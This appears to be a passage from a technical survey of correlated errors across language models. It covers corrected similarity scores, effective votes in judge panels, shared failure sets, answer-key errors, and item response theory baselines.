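*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, by Ross Tieman and Evan Markou, measures how popular each wrong option is instead of assuming an even split. For every question that both models miss, they collect the wrong answers of all the other models and calculate how often two of those answers, picked at random, are the same. Suppose five other models missed each of the last three questions in the table:

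| Question | Wrong answers of five other models | Chance that two match |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | B, B, B, B, B | 100% |
| 9 | C, C, C, C, D | 60% |
| 10 | A, A, C, C, D | 20% |

The average is 60%, so it is no longer surprising that Models 1 and 2 matched on two of their three joint failures.

The 60% then goes into the two-factor measure described earlier. At least one of the two models is wrong on six questions in the table, and they give the same wrong answer on two of those, or 33%. Independent models with the same error rates would both be wrong on 29% of such questions. They would give the same wrong answer on 29% × 1/3, or about 10%, if the wrong options were equally popular, and on 29% × 60%, or about 17%, with the measured popularity. Rescaling the excess as in CAPA gives 0.26 with equal popularity and 0.20 with measured popularity. Most of the remaining excess comes from the models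 missing the same questions, which could happen simply because those questions are hard.

The correction makes a difference. In data from 38 models, Tieman and Markou found that wrong answers from two different models matched up to 3.2 times as often as would be expected from an even split.

However, the corrected score can miss errors that all models share. If every model learned the same falsehood from the same websites, it would be common among the other models' wrong answers, so the correction would remove it as an ordinary popular option. A score of zero therefore means that two models' errors are no more alike than those of models in general, which is weaker than independence. The baseline also depends on which other models the researchers include. Twenty near-copies of one model would make that model's most frequent mistakes look popular. For someone deciding whether to trust a vote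 among models, the uncorrected match rate may matter more, since a shared wrong answer does the same damage whatever its cause.

Another common method is to measure what share of the models that fail a question choose its most popular wrong option. *ADAGE* (2026), which tests models on analogies between proverbs, reports an average share of 65% for Arabic, 62% for Japanese and 53% for Amharic, and compares these with the 33% that would result if wrong answers were spread evenly over three options. But random guesses rarely spread evenly. If ten models guess among three wrong options, the most popular one gets 49% of the guesses on average. Accuracy on Amharic was near chance, so about ten of the 14 models would have failed a typical question, and 53% is barely above what guessing would produce.

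The evidence is stronger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Even if only three models failed a typical question, random guessing among three wrong options would give the most popular one 63% of their answers on average. The shared mistakes also hurt voting. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

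Models may also agree because they tend to pick the same answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models and rotated the options to see whether their choices followed the letter or the content. Apart from overall skill, the tendency to pick certain letters was the largest source of shared patterns in their errors. But this result depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and without it only a smaller pattern remained. Rotating the options is still an easy precaution, especially for weak models that often guess.

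### Results from newer models

The most accurate model in Kim's HELM data was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Goel's judge models date from around the same time. Newer studies use different measures, so they test the earlier conclusions but don't exactly repeat the experiments.

Tieman and Markou had 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, answer questions from ten benchmarks five times. They sorted pairs of models into five groups by how similarly the two models write, which they measured by compressing the texts together. The average corrected score ranged from 0.09 in the least similar group to 0.17 in the most similar. Newer models therefore still share more wrong answers than the popularity of certain options explains, although hard questions may account for part of the excess.

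Gorbett and colleagues also found that models from the same family make more similar errors. With one type of probe, the average φ was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With another type, the averages were 0.42 and 0.35, respectively. Yet choosing models from different families hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second.

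The most recent evidence on judges comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). The study compared three language-model judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no reasoning. All four rated texts such as essays and chatbot replies on scales that human raters had also used. Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets. The language models gave the same wrong rating as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%.

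Even unrelated judges would repeat some of the same errors, for example if all of them were strict. To estimate how many, the researchers checked how often each judge gave the same wrong rating to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. From this, they expected 50.3% of the errors to be repeated. More expensive models from the same three companies did no better, repeating 94.8% of the errors.

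Some of those errors may be matters of opinion. On the datasets with several human raters, the raters disagreed with one another in 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The sample also overrepresents cases where a text strongly suggests one rating. Over all of Jev's errors, the excess was smaller, between 19 and 34 percentage points on six datasets and 9 points on the seventh.

### Comparing pairs of models

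The choice of baseline affects similarity scores much more than it affects the ranking of model pairs. Tieman and Markou calculated both their corrected score and CAPA on eight benchmarks. CAPA was higher, as expected, because it assumes that wrong answers are evenly split, but the two measures ranked the pairs almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 1.00. Benchmark agreement can therefore support the claim that one pair shares more errors than another on a given set of questions, even when the size of the score depends on a doubtful assumption.

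Small differences between pairs of models may still be noise. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) estimated confidence intervals for published comparisons of image classifiers and people. The gap between people and machines was probably real, but the measure was too unstable to distinguish between models. If Model 2 had answered question 10 correctly in the ten-question table, φ would have dropped from 0.41 to 0.17.

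Anyone using such a comparison to choose a second reviewer also needs the joint-failure rate, which is the share of questions that both models fail. It is simple to compute from the graded answers, but it applies to other work only if the models' failures overlap in the same way there.

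## From pairs of agents to whole panels

A panel of nine agents contains 36 pairs, and each pair has its own error correlation. Researchers often condense all of them into one figure, the effective number of votes. This is the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much as that of the correlated panel. For n agents whose errors have a correlation of φ, it is

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

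The average here is the share of the panel that fails on an item. If the agents fail independently, that share stays fairly close to their usual error rate. If their errors are correlated, it varies more from item to item, because nearly all of them fail on some items and nearly none on others.

To derive the formula, suppose every agent has the same error rate p and every pair has the same φ. Each error indicator then has variance v = p(1 − p), and each pair has covariance φv. The variance of the sum of the indicators is n variances plus n(n − 1) covariances, because each pair counts twice. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n²:

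variance of the average = (nv + n(n − 1)φv) / n² = (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)φ)

The average error of m independent voters with the same error rate has variance v/m, where v is the variance of a single voter's error. A panel's effective number of votes is the value of m at which v/m equals the variance of the panel's average error.

The two document reviewers with a φ of 0.4 are worth 2/(1 + 0.4), or about 1.4, independent votes. Ten reviewers with the same correlation are worth about 2.2, and adding more can't raise the total above 1/φ, which is 2.5.

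### An experiment with nine judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three main datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. A hundred people had labeled each item, and their most common label served as the correct answer.

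| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes of nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy of simulated independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective votes of ten human labels | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

On MNLI, φ ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across individual pairs, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Panels of five of the nine models averaged 1.96 effective votes, so the other four models added only about 0.2. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the mean φ to 0.456 and lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

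The vote barely beat the best single model on MNLI and lost to it on the other two datasets. Picking the best model requires some graded items, but even when Kohli used the answer key to give more accurate models more weight, the vote improved by at most 0.2 percentage points on these datasets.

To estimate how accurate the panel would have been if its models had voted independently, Kohli tabulated how often each model gave each label when the answer key's label was "implies", "contradicts" or "neither". A simulation then drew each model's vote separately at random from that model's table and took the majority. The simulated panel was right on 94.0% of MNLI items, and the real panel was right on 72.0%.

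Unanimous votes were also much less reliable than independence would imply. All nine models gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if the votes were independent.

#### How much is due to difficult items?

Models can fail together because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli used disagreement among the human labelers to measure difficulty, sorted the items into three bands, and gave each model a separate table for each band. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the 22-point gap, or 13.5% with ten bands. Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among items with similar human disagreement, which reduced the mean φ from 0.391 to 0.06.

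These results rule out human disagreement as the main explanation, but not difficulty in general. An item can be easy for people and hard for every model, and items in the same band can differ a lot in difficulty. Researchers can also estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, but a weakness shared by all the models then looks like item difficulty.

The human comparison in the last row of the table favors people. Ten human labels are worth 5.79 votes, which implies a φ of about 0.08, a fifth of the models' figure. However, Kohli drew the ten labels at random from the 100 for each item, so no individual's habits carried over from one item to the next. The same 100 labels determined the answer key. If most people share a misconception, it becomes the correct answer in the key, and models that avoid it are counted as wrong.

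The effective number of votes does not predict accuracy either. Kohli also had the nine models choose the better of two chatbot replies in 1,000 items from RewardBench. The panel's effective number of votes was only 1.99, lower than on any of the three main datasets, yet its majority was right 92.7% of the time because the individual models were better at that task.

### Why pairs are not enough

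A deeper limitation of the effective number of votes is that it uses only correlations between pairs of agents. Suppose three agents each fail on 10% of items and every pairwise correlation is zero. Each pair then fails together on 1% of items, as independent agents would, but the pairwise correlations don't determine how often all three fail together.

Call that unknown rate t. Each pair fails without the third agent on 1% − t of items. Each agent fails alone on 8% + t, and no agent fails on 73% − t. None of these can be negative, so t can be anything from 0 to 1%. Here are the two extremes, with independence in between:

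| Items out of 1,000 | All three never fail together | Independent agents | All three fail together as often as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent fails | 730 | 729 | 720 |
| Exactly one fails | 240 | 243 | 270 |
| Exactly two fail | 30 | 27 | 0 |
| All three fail | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| **A majority fails** | **30** | **28** | **10** |

In all three columns, every agent has an error rate of 10%, every φ is zero, and the effective number of votes is three. If the agents are a worker and two backups, the task remains undone only when all three fail, which happens ten times as often in the right-hand column as under independence. If the agents vote on yes-or-no questions, the right-hand column is the best of the three, with a failure rate of 1.0% compared with 2.8% under independence. The vote does better there because all the shared errors fall on the same ten items, so two wrong agents never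 outvote a correct one.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen proves that the error rates of pairs don't determine how often a whole panel fails together. The proof uses three agents that each fail on half the items. In the first version, either zero or two agents fail on each item, and in the second, either one or three do. Every pair fails together equally often in both versions, but all three agents fail together on no items in the first and on 25% in the second.

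### A ceiling on what a panel can achieve

The items that every panel member gets wrong form the shared failure set, and their share of all items, the all-wrong rate β, directly measures how often the whole panel fails. Chen uses β to set a ceiling on accuracy. A system that always outputs one of its members' answers cannot exceed 1 − β accuracy, because on an all-wrong item it has no right answer to choose. The ceiling applies to majority votes, routers (programs that send each question to one model), and any other selection method. A system that writes a new answer, for example by combining correct steps from two failed solutions, could exceed it.

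Chen collected answers from 67 models by 21 providers to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark without answer options. Every model was wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that all the models answered, so β was 5.2% and the ceiling was 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so a perfect selector would have gained 11.2 points.

Real selectors can fall far short of the ceiling. Kohli's nine models all missed the same 51 of 1,000 MNLI items, which puts the ceiling at 94.9%, but their majority vote reached only 72.0%. Chen also tested routers on a 15-model panel, where perfect selection would have added 4.4 points over the best single model. A router trained on past results captured about 9% of that gain, which was not distinguishable from zero. When Chen asked GPT-5-mini to choose a model for each question, it always picked the best overall model and so gained nothing.

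#### The interval around a small count

Seventeen events leave β quite uncertain. Chen reports a Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution, the distribution of a count of failures in a fixed number of independent trials. For a 95% interval, the limits are:

- the lower β, at which 17 or more all-wrong problems out of 330 would occur only 2.5% of the time;
- the upper β, at which 17 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

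For Chen's data, these are 3.0% and 8.1%. The method also works when a panel has no all-wrong questions. With 130 questions, the upper limit is then the β that solves (1 − β)¹³⁰ = 0.025, which is 2.8%.

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time if the items are independent random draws from the tasks of interest. They do not account for a different panel, a different kind of task or grading mistakes.

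Chen uses the lower limit to test whether a selector is worth building. If β on MATH-500 is at least 3.0%, no selector can beat the best single model by more than 97.0 − 83.6 = 13.4 points, ignoring uncertainty in that model's score. If that gain would not justify the cost of running several models, a developer need not build a selector.

### What the pairs predicted

Chen also calculated what β would have been if the correlations between pairs of models fully accounted for how often all the models fail together. The calculation assumes a Gaussian copula, a standard way to combine pairs, in which each model has a hidden score on each problem and fails if the score is below a threshold. The hidden scores follow a bell curve and are correlated across models. With the correlation set to match the pairs, all 67 models should have failed together on 2.1% of problems, or about 7 problems instead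 of the observed 17. Fitting every pair separately gave almost the same prediction, 2.3%.

An earlier version of the analysis made the gap look far larger because Chen mistakenly used the average φ between the models' pass-or-fail results, 0.53, as the correlation between their hidden scores. Reducing a score to pass or fail discards information and weakens the correlation, so the hidden scores must be more closely correlated than the results. The correct figure was 0.78. With 0.53, the predicted β was only 0.16%, and the observed rate appeared to be 32 times the prediction. With 0.78, it was about 2.5 times the prediction, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4.

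In random subsets of the models, the remaining excess grew steadily with panel size, from none for two models, where the prediction matches by construction, to 2.5 times the prediction for all 67. Chen attributes this to a few problems that every model fails, however large the panel. For example, suppose every agent fails on the same 5% of items and each independently fails on 10% of the rest. One agent fails on 14.5% of items, two fail together on 6.0%, and three on 5.1%. Adding more agents brings β closer to 5% but never below it.

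Every model would also be marked wrong on a problem if the answer key were wrong or if the grading program did not recognize the form of a correct answer. The excess on MATH-500 is about ten problems, so ten faulty problems out of 330 could account for all of it.

Chen's grading may have been inaccurate. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models used in education, included 200 problems from MATH-500. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored between 95.5% and 97.5% on them. All three were also in Chen's panel, where no model scored above 83.6%. The two studies used different selections of problems, which may explain part of the difference, but a length limit may also have cut answers short, or the grader may have misread them. Chen had already replaced one grading program after finding that its measure of a model's accuracy was off by 26 points.

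Such faults are less likely in a smaller test on programming problems, because Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models failed on 5 of the 63 problems, or 7.9%, about three times the rate predicted from pairs of models. This makes it more likely that at least part of the excess is real. But with only five such problems, the 95% interval for β is wide, from 2.6% to 17.6%.

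### Removing the answer options

β can differ greatly on the same questions when the answer format changes. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each. In Chen's multiple-choice test of 52 models on 130 questions, at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to write their own answers. Of the 79 questions with a complete set of answers, there were 10 that all 18 models got wrong, so β was 12.7%, with an interval from 6.2% to 22.0%.

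A smaller panel is more likely to fail as a whole, so the change from 52 models to 18 could have raised β by itself. But the questions also became harder. Among the 11 models and the questions common to both tests, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%.

The size of the effect depends on how strictly the answers are graded. Five models compared each written answer with the reference answer, and Chen accepted the majority's verdict. β would have been 24.1% if an answer had needed approval from all five models, and 3.8% if it had needed approval from only one.

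Guessing probably explains much of the contrast. If 18 models all don't know the answer to a question and guess independently among four options, they will all be wrong only 0.6% of the time. With 52 models, this will almost never happen. One lucky guess keeps the question out of the shared failure set, even though nobody could have known which model to trust. A β near zero on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that the same models will rarely all be wrong when they must write their own answers.

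### Reading the shared failure set

The items that every model gets wrong are usually few enough for a person to read them all, and reading them can be more informative than the all-wrong rate. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine of Kohli's models missed, 36 were among the third of items on which people disagreed most (an all-wrong rate of about 11%), and only 5 were among the third on which they disagreed least (1.5%). On 22 of the 51, fewer than half the people had chosen the label in the answer key.

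On about half of the 51 items, the models' wrong answer was "contradicts", although that was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items. The models may all apply the label more broadly than most people would. Whether that counts as a shared weakness or a difference in definitions depends on what the panel is for.

The set of items that every member gets wrong also depends on who is in the panel. Adding a member can shrink this set but never enlarge it, because one right answer removes an item. A β of 5% for 67 models is therefore not comparable to a β of 5% for nine. The β for a large panel also doesn't show how often the three models that someone actually uses will all fail, which has to be counted separately for those three.

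#### A disputed set of 87 items

ELBench has an unusually large shared failure set. One part of the benchmark has 500 four-option multiple-choice items about classroom situations. Jiang and colleagues found that ten models all answered 140 of them correctly and all missed 87, which gives a β of 17.4%. On 53 of those 87, all ten models chose the same wrong option, so providing answer options does not prevent joint failure.

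The researchers attribute the errors to a shared preference for gentle, elaborate replies over ones that serve the stated educational goal. One item asks for the response that best teaches responsibility. The reference answer tells students that standing by while a classmate is bullied is itself wrong, but all ten models chose a softer response that asks students to consider other people's perspectives. On some items, a model's explanation first identified the reference answer as correct and then rejected it as too direct, which is good evidence of a real bias on those items.

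The researchers classified 105 items on which at least eight models chose the same wrong option. On 47 of them, the models had to name the skill that a scenario illustrates, and they tended to choose the skill whose name shared words with the scenario.

Still, each item has only one reference answer, and experienced teachers might disagree with some of them. Jiang and colleagues checked whether they had read the models' choices correctly and found one discrepancy in 5,000 answers. This rules out a software fault, but some reference answers could still be debatable. A better check would have several teachers answer the 87 items without seeing the reference answers or the models' choices. If most of the teachers agreed with the reference answers, the items would be strong evidence of a shared weakness.

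### Mistakes in the answer key

A few wrong answer keys can make independent agents look strongly correlated. Suppose two agents each fail on 5% of correctly keyed items, independently of each other. The key is wrong on 2% of all items, and there the grader marks both agents wrong. Each agent's measured error rate is then 6.9%, and they appear to fail together on 2.2% of items, which gives a φ of 0.28. Nine such agents would appear to be worth only 2.8 independent votes.

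This effect is stronger for more accurate agents, because errors in the answer key make up a larger share of their apparent failures. It may partly explain why Chen's 15 models had a higher average φ on benchmarks they had largely mastered than on a harder one.

Benchmarks commonly have faults in 2% or more of their questions or answer keys. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 15 popular benchmarks by hand. They found faults in 30 of 300 arithmetic word problems from SVAMP, but in only 2 of 270 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU. On most of the 15 benchmarks, faulty questions or keys accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

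Some specialized benchmarks have higher error rates. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in about 42% of the items examined in two test sets for translating sentences into formal logic. Models scored 11 to 23 points higher with the corrected answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports that an automated audit flagged problems in 40 of the 55 question types in a benchmark of medical calculations. Physicians agreed with the audit in all seven of their reviews, a small sample.

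Models still made real errors after Vendrow and colleagues cleaned the data. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it "because it got full of ink", and asks what got full of ink. Most of the models they tested, which were current in January 2025, chose the pen instead of the coffee.

#### Large panels collect bad keys

Answer-key errors make up a larger share of the shared failure set as the panel grows. Imagine a test with 40 hard questions, which each model fails 90% of the time, and 10 questions with wrong keys, on which each model is marked wrong 99% of the time. If models fail independently within each group, three models will all miss about 29 of the hard questions and 10 of the badly keyed ones. Twenty models will all miss about 5 hard questions and 8 badly keyed ones. The badly keyed share rises from a quarter to more than 60%.

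Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Leaving aside six models built only to score replies, there were 27 items that every model got wrong. The researchers judged that none of these was a clear failure by the models, because 22 had the wrong answer key and the other five were matters of preference.

Most of these items ask which of two chatbot replies is better, and the 108 models in a panel will rarely all miss such a question by accident. In one item, a user asked for a program and an explanation, and the key marked a one-sentence description with no code as the better reply. Four of the 22 wrong keys belong to versions of the same fraction problem, so the 22 are not all separate mistakes. The reviewers also knew that every model had rejected the key, which could have influenced them in close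 cases.

Wrong answer keys can spread from one benchmark to another. Land and Bikel traced a calculus question whose original answer, 209.1 meters, was correct. The key became 198.7 meters when the question was converted to multiple choice for MMLU-Pro. JudgeBench, a test for AI judges, then copied the question with its wrong key. Finding the same shared failure in two benchmarks is therefore not independent confirmation if one borrowed questions from the other.

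#### Finding the errors

The pattern of models' answers can help locate wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel looked for items on which stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to match the key. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those that were a matter of preference, about 95% had wrong keys. However, GPT-5.4 made most of those judgments after reading other models' arguments, so an error shared by the strongest models could be mistaken for a correction to the key.

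The method also flagged six questions from GPQA-Diamond, whose answer keys two independent experts had validated. On those questions, weak models seemed to guess while strong ones agreed on a plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel conclude that no one can tell this pattern from a wrong key using the models' answers alone, so someone has to read the question.

Other models can do the reading, but they may disagree about what counts as an error. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined a test set in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors in the human choices. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same pairs, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a human choice wrong.

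Even careful human review can bias β if it covers only the shared failure set, because it can remove joint failures but never add any. Some joint failures are scored as successes because every model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Vendrow and colleagues reviewed only questions that at least one model had missed, and they note that this would overlook such cases. To find them, reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the items that the models passed, without seeing the key or the models' answers.

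## Separating shared weaknesses from hard questions

Two agents can make strongly correlated errors even if all they share is the items they work on. Suppose 900 of 1,000 documents contain an obvious fault, which any agent has a 1% chance of missing, and the other 100 contain a subtle fault, which any agent has a 91% chance of missing. Two agents review all the documents, and on any given document, whether one misses the fault does not affect whether the other does. Each agent misses about 9 obvious faults and 91 subtle ones, an error rate of 10%.

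On a document with a subtle fault, both agents fail with probability 0.91², or about 83%. Over the whole set, they both miss about 83 faults, while independent agents with the same error rates would both miss 10. Their error correlation φ is 0.81, twice that of the first pair of document reviewers.

### Why hard items produce joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved the general result for programs that separate teams write from one specification. Let d be the difficulty of an item, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen agent fails on it. If two agents fail independently on each item, they both fail on that item with probability d². Averaging over all items gives

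P(both fail) = average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

For the documents, d has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0729, so the joint-failure rate is 0.1² + 0.0729, or about 8.3%. Variance is never negative, so the joint-failure rate for agents of this kind is at least the product of their error rates. The two are equal only if every item is equally difficult.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains the result by noting that one failure is evidence that the case is hard. Before anyone reviews a document, there is a 10% chance that its fault is subtle. If the first agent misses the fault, that chance rises to 91%, so the second agent will probably miss it too.

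The problem remains even when error rates are low. Eckhardt and Lee invented a case where about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Their figures imply a φ of only about 0.03, yet two programs fail together about 145 times as often as independent programs would. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take 17 programs, while a calculation that assumed independence would give five.

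Majority voting can even become less accurate as the panel grows. One document reviewer misses 100 faults in 1,000, a majority of three misses 98, and a majority of five misses 99. Most agents fail on the subtle faults, so a larger panel is more likely to outvote the few that succeed. Eckhardt and Lee showed that a larger panel cannot do worse if at most half of the agents fail on each item.

Their formula describes the average pair from a population of possible programs. Two particular programs may still fail on entirely different inputs.

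The result also affects how to interpret the experiments with 27 student programs and 48 programs by coding agents. In both, the researchers calculated the expected number of coincident failures from the programs' failure rates alone. The observed number was higher, but hard inputs could have caused the excess without any link between the programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, groups of programs that failed on the same inputs included different coding agents and programming languages. Hard inputs or an unclear specification would be more likely to produce that pattern than a defect in one company's model.

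### Agents that find different items hard

So far, every agent has found the same documents difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They considered programs from two development methods, each with its own difficulty for every input. Call these difficulties d₁ and d₂. The joint-failure rate becomes

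P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + covariance of d₁ and d₂

A covariance can be negative, so the two programs can fail together less often than independent programs would. Suppose each document reviewer finds 100 documents hard, with the same failure probabilities as before, but the two sets of hard documents overlap only partly:

| Documents that are hard for both agents | Joint failures per 1,000 documents | φ |
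|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | −0.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 42 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 83 | 0.81 |

Each agent has an error rate of 10% in every row, and the two always fail independently on any given document.

Littlewood and Miller's estimate of this covariance was positive for the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative for an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues describe the second case as rather contrived. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system, and concluded that engineers have to measure dependence between programs. Littlewood and Miller also showed that using different methods makes simultaneous failure less likely, which is what matters when one program backs up another. They found no comparably simple rule for a majority vote among three programs.

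### Removing difficulty from the correlation

The covariance between two agents' errors has two parts:

covariance of errors = covariance of d₁ and d₂ + average covariance on a given item

The first part comes from items that are hard for both agents. The second is any further link between them, and it was zero in all the examples above. Suppose the two reviewers who find the same 100 documents hard also share a defect that makes them miss exactly the same 91 subtle faults, although agents in general miss each one with probability 91%. The defect raises their φ only from 0.81 to 0.90. It is much easier to see if we subtract each document's failure probability from the error indicators before correlating them, because the defect then raises the correlation from 0 to 0.48.

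Nobody knows the true failure probabilities, so researchers estimate them with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The steps are:

1. Record which models answered which items correctly.
2. Give every model an ability and every item a difficulty on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). A model has a 50% chance on an item that matches its ability, an 88% chance on an item two units easier, and a 12% chance on one two units harder.
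3. Find the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded results most probable.
4. Subtract the predicted probability from each result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the prediction was 88%, a correct answer leaves a residual of 0.12 and a wrong one leaves −0.88.
5. Correlate two models' residuals over all the items.

The result is the residual correlation. If it is above zero, the two models succeed and fail together more often than their abilities and the items' difficulties predict. Some more flexible versions also estimate each item's discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Others give each model several abilities, such as one for mathematics and one for reading.

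### What is left of the benchmark correlations

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) applied this method to the two leaderboards where Kim and colleagues had found many matching mistakes. Using 72 models from HELM and 451 from Hugging Face, it compared four baselines of independence: Kim's, Goel's, an item response model in which all items are equally difficult, and the same model with a separate difficulty for each item.

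The first three baselines gave roughly similar, mostly positive correlations. Adding item difficulty shrank the correlations sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The last two baselines differ only in item difficulty, so the drop comes from that and not from the change in statistical method.

In this analysis, Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, and a model could succeed on an item by choosing a right option or avoiding a wrong one. A tempting wrong option therefore counts as a difficult item, so the baseline accounts for the popular wrong options discussed earlier.

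#### A baseline can explain too much

Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of joint failures, so small residual correlations don't establish that the models share almost nothing beyond trouble with hard questions. In the extreme case, the baseline has a separate failure probability for every model on every item, set to 1 where the model failed and 0 where it succeeded, which leaves no residuals. Even with less extreme baselines, the residual correlations on both leaderboards shrank toward zero as the researchers gave each model more separate abilities.

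The choice of models used to fit the baseline matters just as much. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained 57 simple classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees and should make similar mistakes. When the researchers fitted the baseline to the forests alone, the forests appeared almost uncorrelated. They appeared similar only as the researchers added other types of classifier to the panel. Likewise, OpenAI's models on HELM appeared unrelated on their own but similar once the panel included other companies' models.

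A weakness that the whole panel shares looks like item difficulty. Similar models can also seem unrelated because of the arithmetic of the fit. A simple fit adjusts each item's difficulty until the predicted number of correct answers matches the actual number, so the residuals for that item add up to roughly zero. This tends to make the average residual correlation slightly negative, even in a panel of near-copies. Slightly negative values are therefore not evidence that the models fail on different items.

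The opposite error is to mistake ordinary difficulty for a weakness that the real models share. In the last step of the classifier experiment, Jo and colleagues added 25 artificial models whose chance of success was the same on every item. A panel with enough such models would start to produce this error.

#### Choosing a baseline

Jo and colleagues recommend three steps:

1. Choose a varied set of models and questions, and decide which baselines are reasonable before looking at the correlations. This means deciding whether to treat agreement due to accuracy, item difficulty or shared training as expected, or as part of what you want to detect.
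2. Calculate the correlations under each of those baselines. If they agree, the conclusion is defensible.
3. If they disagree, look for a pattern that explains why.

Jo and colleagues followed their own advice and estimated two abilities for each model. When they plotted the results for HELM, the models fell along a single line that tracked overall accuracy. One ability therefore describes these models well, but this could be because the models are independent or because they are all too similar for their common weaknesses to show. The researchers conclude that the HELM data cannot show which explanation is right.

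The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that corresponded to developer and model family. The clusters had little to do with accuracy, and strength in different subjects did not explain them. This is better evidence of shared weaknesses, although it depends on how the researchers interpreted a plot.

### Repeated answers to the same question

Asking a model the same question many times gives a direct estimate of its typical error on that question, without relying on other models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, did this with 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers from fifteen open-weight models, about 350 per model and question. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1.

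The researchers split each error into the model's average error on that question and a residual for the individual answer. Within teams of identical models, the residuals were almost uncorrelated, with correlations from −0.010 to 0.032. But across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, and those in two answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591.

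The near-zero residual correlations are unsurprising because the team members were separate samples from one model with one prompt. Even when answers are independent on a given item, combining them may reduce error very little. Combining 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been equally scattered but centered on the truth, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

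The correlation of 0.591 between different models is harder to explain by question difficulty alone. On a hard numerical question, one model could guess far too high and another far too low, and their errors would cancel out. These models tended to err in the same direction, partly because all of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After the researchers removed that trend, the correlation between two models' average errors was still between 0.60 and 0.69 on measures that limit the influence of extreme questions.

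Fortuna and Bertalanič do not identify the cause of the models' shared error. The models may have learned the same wrong facts, or the questions may lead them to the same wrong assumption. Errors in the answer key are probably not the main explanation, because removing the 5.5% of questions that an audit flagged changed the shared error by only about 5%.

Mixing models helped a little. A team of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average team made of copies of a single model from the five, but it did no better than a team made of copies of the best one. Debate did not help much either. After three rounds, the answers within a team were 93% less spread out, but the error they shared on each question had hardly changed.

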